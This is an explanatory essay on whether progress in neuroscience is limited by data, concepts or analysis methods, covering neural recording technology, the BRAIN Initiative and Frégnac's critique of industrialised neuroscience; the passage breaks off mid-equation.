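# Whether data or concepts limit progress in neuroscience

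## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Neuroscientists, who study how nervous systems work, disagree about what limits progress in their field. Some say it lacks data, because nobody has yet recorded enough of a brain, fast enough and for long enough, to see how it works. Others say that laboratories already collect more data than they can make sense of, and that the field instead lacks theories, careful descriptions of behaviour, or methods of analysis that could recover an explanation from the data. The answer affects how funders should divide their money and what anyone should expect from a complete map of a brain.

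A recent experiment on mice shows how the disagreement arises. The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of laboratories in Europe and the United States using the same task and methods, trained 139 mice to make a simple decision. A patterned patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water if it turned a wheel the correct way to bring the patch to the centre. Thin probes recorded activity from 279 brain areas during the task. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, found signals of the coming choice in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum before the wheel moved. This rules out the idea that a few specialised areas handle such a decision alone. But the data could not show whether each of these regions makes its own contribution to the decision.

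Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) had set out the consortium's plan eight years earlier in *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, where they called the neural basis of decision-making "elusive". The map shows where and when choice signals appear, but how the mouse chooses is still an open question, and scientists who accept every number in the map can disagree about what to do next. One will want to record more neurons at once and silence areas one by one. Another will say that nobody has stated precisely enough what the mouse has to compute, so nobody knows what to look for. A third may suspect that the statistical tools would miss the answer even if the data contained it.

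### Neurons, spikes and ways of measuring them

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives, processes and transmits information. It signals mainly through spikes, which are brief electrical impulses. Spikes travel along the neuron's fibres to synapses, the contact points where it affects other neurons.

The older, electrical way to detect spikes uses a fine electrode in the tissue to sense the small voltage changes that nearby neurons produce. The mouse experiment used Neuropixels, silicon probes with many recording sites along a thin shank. Mediafax's *Ce este Neuropixels, tehnologia care revoluționează studiul creierului* reports that the first version, from 2017, had 960 sites and could read 384 of them at once, that the 2021 version has 5,120 and can read 1,536, and that about 1,700 laboratories use the probes.

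Each recording site picks up several cells, and each cell shows up on several neighbouring sites, so software has to work out which spikes came from which cell. This step is called spike sorting, and *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) explains it clearly. It affects headline neuron counts. The mouse map's count of 621,733 neurons includes clusters that mix several cells. After strict quality checks, Meshulam and colleagues had 75,708 well-isolated neurons, an average of 108 per probe.

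In optical recording, researchers engineer an animal so that its neurons make a fluorescent protein whose brightness changes with activity, then film the brain through a microscope. In calcium imaging, the protein responds to calcium, which enters a neuron after it spikes. This signal is indirect, and slow enough to blur fast activity. Voltage imaging measures the cell's voltage itself and can detect single spikes, but it is much harder to do across many cells.

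A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the connections between them, whereas both kinds of recording show activity. To make one, researchers usually preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. They have completed connectomes for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, but only for parts of the mouse brain. Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* describes a map of one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, containing around 82,000 neurons and more than 500 million synapses, together with recordings of activity from tens of thousands of those neurons.

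Neither a recording nor a wiring map shows what causes what. An area may become active before a choice because it drives the choice, or because it receives a copy of a decision another area has made. To tell these apart, researchers use perturbation, which means silencing, removing or stimulating a component and seeing what changes. The most precise common tool is optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and switch them on or off with light. Perturbation has already cast doubt on some plausible accounts of decisions. Meshulam and colleagues note that earlier studies had picked out regions that seemed to accumulate evidence for a choice, and that other experimenters then found an animal could sometimes do without such a region with little change in its behaviour.

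A tuning curve, a term older than most of this equipment, is a plot of how strongly one neuron responds as a stimulus or a movement varies. An experimenter might show an animal lines at different angles, count a neuron's spikes at each angle and find that it fires most for vertical lines. For decades this was the standard description of what a neuron does, and it covers only one neuron at a time.

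### How fast recording has grown

In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) surveyed 56 studies across about five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously had doubled about every 7.4 years (± 0.4). They compared this trend to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip. They forecast that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years.

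Fifteen years is about two doublings, or a fourfold rise. That fits the starting point of about 250 neurons for electrode arrays, reported soon afterwards in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013). The forecast turned out to be modest, since high-density probes could record several thousand neurons at once by 2025, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work towards computer models that reproduce whole brains. The often-repeated doubling time is also uncertain. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson later redid the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. His running tally, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven years.

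Optical methods reach far higher counts. The Transmitter's *‘Light beads’ method images activity across the mouse brain* describes a microscope that follows more than a million neurons in about 16 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. Earlier versions of the method reached 12,000. Imaging this many neurons is usually slower. Rockefeller University's *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring* describes a faster instrument, from the same university as the light beads microscope, that takes up to 2,000 frames a second and covers nearly 200 neurons.

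Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no method had yet captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. A microscope from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology addresses this gap. Infobae's *Por primera vez, científicos del MIT logran mapear un cerebro completo* (2026) reports that it uses voltage imaging to scan a zebrafish's whole brain 200 times a second, fast enough to follow individual spikes in neurons spread across the brain.

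Some of the largest neuron counts are totals from many separate sessions. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used calcium recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice over 323 sessions, or about 7,000 neurons per session. The mouse decision map is also a pooled dataset. Researchers can use pooled data to measure how common a response is across the brain, but not to see how a neuron in one mouse varies from moment to moment with a neuron in another. Many theories of how brains compute are about how neurons vary together.

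In the same paper, Stevenson and Kording tested whether recording more neurons helps different models predict a neuron's spikes. Tuning-curve models did not improve as the recordings grew, since they fit each neuron separately. Models that let neurons influence one another did improve, roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, *N*. Musacchio stresses that this logarithmic rise holds for recordings that miss most of a neuron's inputs, and should level off as recordings become more complete.

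If accuracy rises as *a* + *b* log *N*, every doubling of *N* adds the same amount, *b* log 2. Because *N* doubles about every seven years, exponential growth in recording would then improve prediction only linearly over time, and only for people who use the right class of model.

### What "limited" means

A central question in the dispute is how much neuroscientists would learn by recording from more neurons. Neuroscience is data-limited if more or better measurements would speed up understanding the most. It is concept-limited if better theories, questions or descriptions of the task the brain performs would do so. It is method-limited if its ways of analysing data could not recover the right explanation even from complete data, so that better methods would help most.

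These are claims about the margin, in the economist's sense. They concern how best to use the next million dollars or the next year of a good scientist's time, not whether the other inputs have value. Someone who thinks the field is short of concepts can consistently believe that theory without data is worthless. The debate is heated in large part because people mistake a claim about what to fund next for a judgment on all past spending.

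Florian Engert collects enormous amounts of data, but he has expressed both concept-limited and method-limited views. His team at Harvard produced the first full image of neural activity in a zebrafish brain, and he worked with the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to build tools for measuring neural activity. In ScienceNordic's *Big data* (2016), he called large datasets "absolutely necessary and absolutely insufficient". He took a concept-limited view when he said that the design of the experiment makes a map useful. He also took a method-limited view, wanting projects to put their effort into algorithms that extract spikes and wiring from the raw images. After that, he said, there would be no big data left to worry about.

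A claim about what limits progress at the margin also applies only to a particular time. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected new molecular tools to improve experiments so much that the bottleneck would eventually move from obtaining data to interpreting it. On that view, the data-limited camp could be right about one decade but not the next, or about the mouse but not the worm.

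"Data" also needs defining. Zanichelli and colleagues call current brain models "severely data-constrained", but more of the usual recordings would not satisfy them. They want wiring and activity data from the same animal, which are exceptionally rare, and they want perturbation experiments, because many different settings of a model often fit passive recordings equally well. Choosing measurements that would distinguish between those settings takes some idea of how the system might work, so here a shortage of data is hard to separate from a shortage of ideas.

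By contrast, *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) asked what the field had learned from its large recordings, given that many of the recorded neurons do not respond to the task at all. The paper credited these recordings with four unexpected insights, but later results support its concern. In the mouse map, about 4 per cent of neurons tracked the direction of the coming choice in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, after the analysis accounted for the stimulus and for which side had been more likely.

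### What would count as understanding

All of these claims say that something would speed understanding most, and the parties do not mean the same thing by the word.

Some researchers judge progress by how well a model predicts neural activity. Willeke and colleagues trained a large artificial network to predict the activity of mouse neurons from what the animal saw, how it moved and what other neurons were doing. Accuracy kept rising as they added data, while the gains from a bigger network levelled off, and they concluded that such models "remain data-limited". By this standard, their conclusion is well supported. But perfect predictions would not necessarily mean that anyone understood the mouse's visual cortex, because scientists might be unable to explain either the network or the cortex.

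Zanichelli and colleagues draw a related distinction between a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, and an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

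Others judge understanding by successful intervention or repair. On this view, a scientist understands a circuit when she can predict what will happen if she silences part of it, or can restore a function lost to injury. This is a harder test than predicting activity in an undisturbed brain. The silencing experiments show that activity in an area can predict an animal's choice very well even though the animal can still make the choice without that area. Intervention may be all that matters to a clinician, but a treatment can work long before anyone knows why, so control does not guarantee an explanation either.

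The most demanding standard is an account of the algorithm, the procedure by which the brain gets from its inputs to its actions. In the mouse task, for example, the screen stayed blank on some trials and the mouse had to guess. One side was correct 80 per cent of the time for 20 to 100 trials in a row, and then the favoured side switched without warning. The mice guessed right 58.7 per cent of the time, which is better than chance, and took about 5 to 10 trials to adjust after a switch. So they were keeping some kind of running estimate of which side was favoured, but not using it perfectly, since always picking the favoured side would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. An account of the algorithm would explain what that estimate is, how each reward or failure changes it, and how the mouse weighs it against a faint image on the screen. It might also explain why the mice fell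 short. The vision scientist David Marr treated the algorithm as a separate level of explanation from the neurons that carry it out.

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once people state their standard for progress. Research on the visual cortex can be data-limited if the goal is to predict its activity, and concept-limited if the goal is to find its algorithm. People still disagree about which goal neuroscience should pursue, and about whether progress toward one leads to progress toward the others.

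### Crick's complaint of 1979

The dispute is older than big datasets. In 1979 Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson and later turned to the brain, published an essay in *Scientific American* called "Thinking about the Brain". Its central complaint, as quoted by the history site Brewminate, was that the field had many approaches but no "broad framework of ideas" for making sense of them together. Crick added that genetics and biochemistry had once been in the same position, until molecular biology got them out of it. He also compared the fields in a lecture on neurobiology, where he introduced himself as a newcomer to the subject and contrasted it with that morning's session on molecular biology, which had been "very compact".

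Extending Stevenson and Kording's trend back from 250 neurons in 2013 suggests that a leading laboratory in 1979 could record about ten at a time. The complaint about missing ideas is therefore older than the large datasets that people now blame for it. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain what trained artificial networks do, have also become interested in the complaint, because they can read out every unit and connection in their systems and still disagree about what would count as an explanation.

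Crick did not seem to think that only concepts limited progress. The same essay described three experimental methods that brain research needed, beginning with a way to find all the connections to a single neuron.

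## The case for building tools and collecting data first

Crick's 1979 list of missing methods also included a way to switch off every neuron of one type without disturbing the rest. Optogenetics began to make this possible in 2005. People who want neuroscience to put tools first think much of its history follows this pattern. They say the field was short of ideas partly because nobody could run the experiments that would have suggested or tested them.

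Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues (2015) wrote in *The BRAIN Initiative* that neuroscientists have never lacked drive or curiosity, but that the technology of each era has often limited what they could find out. On this view, a lack of data limits progress in neuroscience, and older instruments could not collect the kind of data the field needs.

### The Brain Activity Map

In September 2011, 25 researchers met in England to discuss how neuroscience and nanoscience could help each other. Yuste (2017), in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, recalls proposing in the last session that they record "every spike from every neuron" in a circuit. Several people objected that this was impossible, would cost too much, or would produce more data than they could handle. The geneticist George Church replied that critics had said the same about the Human Genome Project. That evening he, Yuste and three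 others circulated a rough draft of a proposal, which they called the Brain Activity Map.

In *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics*, Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues (2012) made the scientific case for recording the full activity of complete neural circuits. They argued that a circuit's function is emergent, meaning it arises from the coordinated activity of many neurons and cannot be found in any one of them. An electrode samples a few cells out of thousands, which they compared to watching a high-definition television programme through one or a few pixels. Alzforum's *Proposed Brain Activity Map Seeks to Crack Neuronal Code* describes a plan to begin with small animals such as the worm and the fly, using calcium imaging.

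The proposal has done well as an engineering forecast. In 2013 the group aimed to record tens of thousands of neurons within five years, hundreds of thousands within ten, and a million within fifteen. The light beads microscope passed a million well ahead of that schedule, though it relied on the slow calcium signal. Extrapolations in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* put the recording of every neuron in a mouse brain between two decades and a century away.

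The scientific argument is harder to assess because it contains two claims. The first, that some properties of a circuit do not show up in single cells, is certainly true. The second, that researchers therefore need to record all or nearly all of the cells, does not follow. The group hoped to describe emergent properties of circuits as physicists had described emergent states of matter such as magnetism and superconductivity. But physicists explained magnets without tracking every atom. They worked out which bulk quantities mattered, such as the overall magnetisation, and measured those.

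### What sparse data leave open

There is also a statistical case for recording many neurons together. Suppose neurons A and B each fire or stay silent at random, independently and with even odds, and neuron C fires whenever exactly one of them does. C depends completely on A and B, but any two of the three neurons appear unrelated. For example, C fires half the time whether or not A fires. Recordings of each pair in turn, however long, would fit the theory that all three neurons are independent, and only a recording of all three at once would rule it out.

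Sparse recordings often leave it unclear why two neurons tend to fire together. The first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or a third cell may drive both. If nobody recorded the third cell, all three explanations remain possible. Sparse recordings also capture a much smaller share of groups of cells than of single cells. Recording *n* neurons at random from a circuit of *N* captures about (*n*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup> of all groups of *k* neurons. With 1,000 neurons out of 100,000, that is one cell in 100, one pair in 10,000 and one group of three in a million.

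Recording many neurons at once has already shown that some apparent noise is signal. When an animal becomes more or less engaged in a task, the activity of many neurons shifts together. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* notes that someone recording one neuron at a time would have seen this shift as random variation between trials.

In *Neural Circuit Mapping Project*, Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues (2012) hoped to go further and infer a circuit's wiring from a complete record of its spikes. A complete record would remove hidden causes inside the circuit, but inputs from outside could still lead to wrong inferences, and when cells fire together it can be hard to tell which ones caused the others to fire. The plan drafted in 2011 therefore asked for tools to manipulate every neuron as well as record it.

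Recording more neurons also makes the analysis harder. If each of 100 neurons is either active or silent at a given moment, there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible joint patterns. An hour of recording at 100 snapshots a second gives 360,000 examples, which is far too few to tabulate how often each pattern occurs, so analysts have to assume some structure in advance.

Real populations of neurons often use only a few of the activity patterns available to them. In one study of monkeys' higher visual cortex, researchers could decode the animal's choice almost as well from the single strongest pattern of shared activity as from the whole dataset. This makes large recordings easier to analyse, but it weakens the case for recording everything. If a few shared patterns carry the information that matters for behaviour, a moderate sample of neurons may be enough to find them.

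Researchers could test whether their conclusions depend on how many neurons they record. Calcium imaging already covers nearly the whole nervous system of some small animals, including the worm *C. elegans* and the larval zebrafish. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* suggests discarding part of such a recording to see which conclusions researchers can no longer draw.

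The case for collecting data first is strongest where nobody can say what a brain area is for. In vision, researchers can start by working out what problem the animal has to solve, as Marr recommended. *Neural system prediction and identification challenge* points out that this approach has worked less well for areas involved in cognition, far from the senses and muscles, where researchers often have no plausible account of the problem. When they can't start from the problem, a good recording at least gives them a pattern to explain.

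### What BRAIN 2025 asked for

President Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, asked 15 neuroscientists to plan its part. Their report, NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014), rests on a diagnosis of a missing scale. Researchers could study genes, synapses and single neurons in fine detail, or see the whole brain coarsely with scanners. Between these lay the thousands to millions of neurons that make up a working circuit, and the group thought new tools could finally reach them. It set seven priorities:

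1. Make a census of brain cell types, and find ways to target each type.
2. Map wiring at every scale, from synapses to the whole brain.
3. Record the activity of large populations of neurons.
4. Build tools that change activity, to test what causes what.
5. Develop theory, models and statistical methods.
6. Study the human brain, including in patients who already have implanted devices.
7. Combine all of these to explain how activity produces thought and action.

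Critics call this programme "tools-first", and its timetable supports that description. The group proposed ten years of work from 2016, with the first five mainly on technology and the second five mainly on discovery. It wrote that technical limits on experiments restrict progress "to a large extent", and compared scientists using the new recording tools to Galileo with his telescope. But it also wrote that its focus was "not on technology per se" and that new discoveries should guide tool-building even in the first five years.

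The label fits the group's treatment of theory less well. Theory has its own priority area, and its chapter is the longest of the seven in the part of the report on goals and costs, at about 11 pages against 9 for recording. The group also counted knowing a circuit's algorithms as part of understanding the circuit. Much of the work it gave to theorists does come after the data, since it wanted new theory partly because new kinds of data were arriving faster and faster. But Jorgenson and colleagues, who were members of the group and officials involved in the programme, also wanted theory to guide measurement. Theorists could show where rival ideas make different predictions, or work out how finely experimenters need to divide neurons into types to explain a given computation.

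The critics have a stronger case on behaviour. The group wrote that nothing in neuroscience makes sense except in the light of behaviour, and it called for better behavioural analysis, but it did not give behaviour a priority area of its own. The report's scientific review has about one page on behaviour and eight on recording. The summary by Jorgenson and colleagues puts better behavioural analysis at the end of the area on causal tools, with the aim of making it as precise as the new recordings and manipulations. This treats behaviour mainly as one more thing to measure well, whereas critics wanted researchers to work out what an animal is doing, and what that requires of its brain, before deciding which neurons to record.

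The programme was more modest than its reputation in two other ways. The 2014 report referred to recording from complete networks, but a year later Jorgenson and colleagues asked for dense samples, with complete recordings only in some test cases. They also acknowledged that raw data was not always in short supply. For the finest wiring maps, analysis was the main barrier, because tracing the cells took orders of magnitude longer than taking the images.

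They expected discoveries to come from small groups in hundreds of laboratories, and said a central committee should not dictate the answers. The programme soon added larger projects. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* describes a cell census that launched in 2017, with $250 million planned over five years, and required its laboratories to agree on common standards and methods. In 2019 a second working group reviewed the initiative in a report called BRAIN 2.0. The report kept the seven priorities but recommended several large coordinated projects, including a connectome of the whole mouse brain and an atlas of human brain cells. The first plan had promised a shift from tools to discovery after five years. BRAIN 2.0 kept that aim but also made large shared datasets a bigger part of the programme.

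### Whether new instruments start revolutions

Supporters of these programmes can also appeal to the history of science. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Imagined Worlds* (1997) that new tools open new directions in science much more often than new concepts do. He thought that new concepts explain familiar things in new ways, whereas new tools reveal things that nobody has yet explained. In *Image and Logic* (1997), a study of particle detectors, the historian Peter Galison showed that the people who built and used the instruments had their own traditions, which often continued through changes in theory. The philosopher John Bickle made the case for tools in neuroscience in a 2016 paper, "Revolutions in Neuroscience", claiming that the field's revolutions of the previous 60 years had depended entirely on new experimental tools. His main examples included genetically engineered mice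 and optogenetics.

Yuste gives an example from his student days. In December 1988 he used a calcium-sensitive dye on a slice of developing rat cortex and found that it had stained every neuron. When he made time-lapse films of such slices, the cells blinked. His supervisor, Larry Katz, blamed a flickering lamp in the microscope and told him to replace it. Yuste instead added a toxin that blocks spikes, and the blinking stopped. He had found groups of neurons that fired together without a stimulus, though he had not been looking for them.

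Large recordings have produced similar surprises. When experimenters could record only a few cells, they usually picked ones that responded strongly to whatever they were studying. Once they recorded broadly and filmed the animals' movements, they found that fidgets unrelated to the task affected neurons across much of the brain, even in trained mice doing a demanding task. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* calls this unexpected, because one would assume that task-related signals would dominate.

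But someone still has to decide what an instrument should measure, and for the Brain Activity Map that decision came from a theory. As a young researcher at Bell Labs, Yuste defended the standard view, which explains each neuron by the stimuli that drive it. Over lunch, David Tank and John Hopfield argued for networks instead. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in the 1940s that learning binds neurons into assemblies, and in 1982 Hopfield had published a mathematical model in which neurons with feedback connections settle into stable joint patterns, which could store memories. By the time Yuste left Bell Labs, the network view had convinced him. If memories are patterns spread across many cells, recording cells one at a time will miss them, so he had a theoretical reason to want to record every neuron at once.

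Even the choice to record spikes involves a theory, because any practical instrument leaves things out. Some engineers have hoped to map the brain with as few assumptions as possible, so that their data stay useful if current theories turn out to be wrong. But a record of every spike would miss the chemicals that change how strongly neurons affect one another. NIH's working group said these chemicals can in effect "rewire" a circuit. A connectome also leaves out much of this, along with differences in the channels that shape each cell's electrical response. *In Silico* warns that models built on connections alone may be severely limited as a result.

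Older cases are mixed as well. Jorgenson and colleagues cite Santiago Ramón y Cajal, whose microscope helped him lay the foundation for the view that the nervous system consists of separate cells. But Camillo Golgi, who invented the stain Cajal relied on, also used a microscope and concluded that nerve fibres formed a continuous network. They still disagreed when they shared a Nobel Prize in 1906. Their microscopes had not settled the question, but electron microscopes did in the 1950s by showing the gap between neurons.

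The experiment that made Yuste want a career in basic research needed no new instrument. Leslie Barnett, who had worked with Crick and Sydney Brenner, told him how the three of them had found that the genetic code is read in groups of three letters. They added mutations one at a time to a virus that infects bacteria, and the virus returned to normal at every third mutation. Barnett said the experiment took an afternoon. It was possible because they had a precise question about how many letters make up a word of the code.

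Bickle says that a revolutionary tool begins with a "motivating problem" that existing methods cannot solve. With optogenetics, the problem was how to find out what a particular type of cell does in a working brain, and researchers could pose it without a general theory of the brain. History is therefore good evidence that tools can come before the theories that explain their results, but much weaker evidence for building tools before anyone has a question for them.

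### Engert's middle position

Others made this point as the new programmes began. *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits*, a 2014 review, predicted that the new mapping tools would soon produce a huge amount of data, then asked, "what is the question?" *In Silico* later asked how to design a brain activity map that would lead to a conclusive understanding, and recommended having several competing theories available.

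Florian Engert accepts much of the argument on each side. He considers large datasets necessary but insufficient, and he thinks the small, information-rich dataset that software extracts from the huge raw one matters most in the end.

The electron microscope images used to map a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex take up more than a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. A list of the 500 million synapses, with one eight-byte number for the sending cell and another for the receiving cell, would need only about eight gigabytes. But someone has to decide what goes into the list. This one leaves out the size of each synapse, which is related to its strength, so it would be of little use for testing a theory in which learning changes the strength of connections but not which cells connect.

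The same applies to what the animal does during the recording. Suppose two theories of how a zebrafish steers make the same predictions in still water but different ones in a current. Ten minutes of recording in a current might distinguish between them, but a week of recording in still water could not, despite producing an enormous dataset.

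## Frégnac's case that data collection has outrun ideas

Engert thinks a well-designed experiment makes a large dataset useful. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist at the University of Paris-Saclay, is more pessimistic. In a 2017 review in *Science*, "Big data and the industrialization of neuroscience", he argued that large programmes were producing data faster than anyone could turn them into explanations. By industrialisation he means huge coordinated research projects built around massive databases. He had worked on such projects himself, coordinating the biology in a series of European consortia for almost 15 years.

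Frégnac (2018), in *"Big Data" and Industrialisation of Neurosciences*, asks whether industrial methods are the soundest way to learn about the brain, whether anyone has a safe roadmap, and whether these methods guarantee a better understanding. Across the review and his later essays, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Data are not knowledge, and neuroscientists have no definite strategy for turning one into the other.
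2. Available technology, more than ideas, now decides what they study.
3. They often cannot fill the gaps by combining data from different species, brain states and laboratories.
4. They have no agreed route from measurements of neurons to an account of the mind.
5. Large programmes win support with promises, and other approaches lose out.

He concludes that neuroscientists should find out what is blocking progress before they scale anything up.

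Frégnac makes a scientific claim, that data collected without hypotheses do not accumulate into theory, and a sociological one, that industrial organisation distorts what scientists choose to do. Either could be true without the other. A well-run consortium could leave scientists' choices undistorted and still fill a database that produces no theory, and a programme could crowd out better work while producing excellent theory. Testing the first claim means looking at what researchers have learned from large datasets, while testing the second means looking at how funders and laboratories changed their plans when the large programmes arrived.

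### Data and knowledge

In the 2017 review, Frégnac complained of an "overflow of data without definite strategies to convert it into knowledge". *Technology is a useful servant but a dangerous master* (2017), a sympathetic commentary on Le blog de Ben Ari, quotes the passage. Knowledge here means something close to understanding, an account of causes that predicts new cases.

One reason to doubt that data alone can produce a theory is that even finding a pattern requires an assumption. Suppose two neurons each fire ten spikes a second on average, and an analyst counts how often both fire within the same hundredth of a second. If they fire independently at a steady rate, this happens about once a second by chance. But suppose both fire at 2 spikes a second while the animal is drowsy and 18 while it is alert, and it spends half its time in each state. The average is still ten, but chance coincidences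 rise to about 1.6 a second, even if the cells have no connection. The analyst needs some idea of how alertness affects firing rates before she can tell whether 1.6 is more than chance would produce. In *How Blue is the Sky?*, Frégnac (2021) raises this problem for patterns found in simulated brains, where he calls the choice of a chance baseline a difficult theoretical issue, but the problem also applies to recordings.

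Frégnac contrasts brain research with particle physics. In particle physics, theorists help design the big instruments and experiments before anyone collects data, so that the results can confirm or refute their predictions. In data-driven brain projects, he says, theorists get involved after the data are collected, and building a massive database without a theoretical framework could waste energy, time and money.

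The comparison with physics supports Frégnac's argument less than it seems to, because physicists could plan a collider around a theory that already made precise predictions. Frégnac himself says that brain science has no unifying theory. If theory has to come first, his advice can only mean starting from smaller theories of particular functions.

Data can also be useful for a theory that nobody held when they were collected. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses from the observations of Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Sun went round the Earth. Standardised brain recordings could be used in the same way, and Frégnac does not object to this in principle. He describes the classic kind of "virtual" experiment as one that tests new hypotheses on real data collected to test other hypotheses.

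But Brahe knew to record where each planet was and when. Neuroscientists disagree about what to record, so a recording may leave out what a later theory needs. Reusing the same recordings also produces false discoveries. If 100 teams each test a different wrong idea and accept a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive, about five will appear to succeed. A consortium can reduce this risk by holding back some of its data for a final test.

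Frégnac's account of the field's history is more doubtful than his logic. The Hammock Papers (2020), a blog, quotes him recalling that 20 or 30 years earlier (roughly 1987 to 1997), information about the brain's anatomy and physiology was "relatively scarce", while an understanding of the mind seemed within reach. But Churchland and Sejnowski described neuroscience as "data rich, but theory poor" in the early 1990s, according to *Radical embodied cognitive neuroscience*, a 2014 paper. Their description, like Crick's complaint of 1979, supports Frégnac's view that theory is scarce, but the shortage began before the big programmes.

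### Whether technology sets the questions

Most of the genetic tools for watching and controlling neurons work best in mice, so a laboratory that wants to use them has a strong reason to study mice, whatever its question. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, wants researchers to choose a species for its behaviour and mental abilities, and to build the tools first if none exist for that species. He worries that useful older data from animals now out of fashion, such as cats and electric fish, will sit on laboratory shelves in formats that nobody converts.

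He also thinks better instruments keep drawing researchers towards finer detail. A project that begins with cells moves on to synapses and then to molecules, with more to explain at each level. He compares this to opening Pandora's box.

Frégnac's evidence that ideas have not kept up is mostly his own judgment. Looking back in 2023 on ten years of the Human Brain Project, a European programme that set out to simulate the human brain, he wrote that technologies had "progressed remarkably" but the driving concepts were "largely unchanged". Many neuroscientists would agree, but he doesn't list those concepts or say what would count as a change in one. The discovery that fidgeting affects neurons across much of the mouse brain counts somewhat against him, since it came from broad recording and changed how people interpret neural activity during a task, though it did not produce a new theory of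 how the brain makes decisions.

### Combining data from many laboratories

Frégnac doubts that pooling the recordings laboratories have collected over decades is a good way to build a large dataset, particularly for recordings of activity. A neuron in a slice of rat brain at room temperature has lost most of its normal inputs and may behave quite differently from the same kind of neuron in a living animal. Even in living animals, responses vary with alertness and with what the animal is doing. If the experimenters did not note these conditions, nobody can reconstruct them later. Frégnac wrote in 2023 that comparisons between data from slices and from living brains were still inconclusive or superficial.

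Many ideas about neural coding come from experiments on rodents. Frégnac also thinks some projects applied these ideas to the human brain too readily, after too little work on monkeys and other mammals closer to us.

Averaging accurate measurements can produce a model that doesn't work. Suppose a cell keeps a steady rhythm only when the strengths of two of its ion channels multiply to about 16. One animal has strengths of 2 and 8, another has 8 and 2, and both cells work. The average strengths are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a model built from them would fail. Eve Marder, in *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders* (2021), criticised a proposal for brain simulation because it averaged away the biological richness its proponents claimed to respect. She thought much of the work under the American BRAIN Initiative faced the same difficulty, since nobody knew how to handle large numbers of neurons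 that are each complex and variable. Frégnac agrees that differences between cells may carry information, and that treating them as noise can discard it.

These are good reasons to distrust pooled old data, but they are also reasons to coordinate new experiments. Suppose one laboratory trains mice to press a lever and finds choice signals in a brain area, while another trains mice to turn a wheel and finds none there. The cause might be the task or the laboratory, and more data from either laboratory would not settle which, because the two always change together. If both laboratories run the same task with the same methods, the remaining differences come from the laboratories and the animals, and testing several animals in each laboratory separates those two. Small groups working independently cannot make this comparison.

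The International Brain Laboratory, which produced the mouse decision map, made this kind of comparison possible. *Open Data In Neurophysiology*, a 2025 review, reports that the laboratory's data show that standardizing data collection can greatly reduce variability, but that different analyses of the same dataset can still meaningfully change the result. Coordination therefore answers much of Frégnac's complaint about pooling, but it doesn't settle how to choose the right analysis.

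Sharing data also lets outsiders check results. In *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, de Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023) argue that instruments are now so complex that exact replication is impractical, which makes shared data essential for trust. They say open sharing is still the exception in their field.

Frégnac's position is closer to this than his titles suggest. He wants laboratories to agree on common labels and standards before they collect anything, and he praises the International Brain Laboratory as an example of how to organise a team. He also objects when governments say enough data may already have been collected, because he fears they will use this as a reason to stop funding experiments. So he thinks the field has too much data of some kinds and too little of others.

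### The missing roadmap

In the talk *Industrialisation of neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (December 2017), Frégnac asked what the main conceptual bottlenecks would be whether or not the technology worked. A clear example is how much detail matters, which anyone drawing a roadmap from neurons to mind would have to settle. Six years later he wrote that researchers still had not decided whether a useful simulation needed only spikes or also events inside cells, chemical signals and the non-neuronal cells called glia.

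Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed a practical rule in 2015, modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game. Under this rule, a modeller should add a mechanism to a simulation only if a trained observer could detect its effect on a chosen set of measurements. Frégnac replies that whether the observer can detect the effect depends on which measurements are chosen, and that important differences may not show up in spikes.

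His example is shunting inhibition, in which channels open that hold a cell at its resting voltage. Take a cell that rests at −70 millivolts and fires when its voltage rises above −50. In a simple model, its voltage settles at

*V* = −70 × (10 + *i*) / (10 + *i* + *e*),

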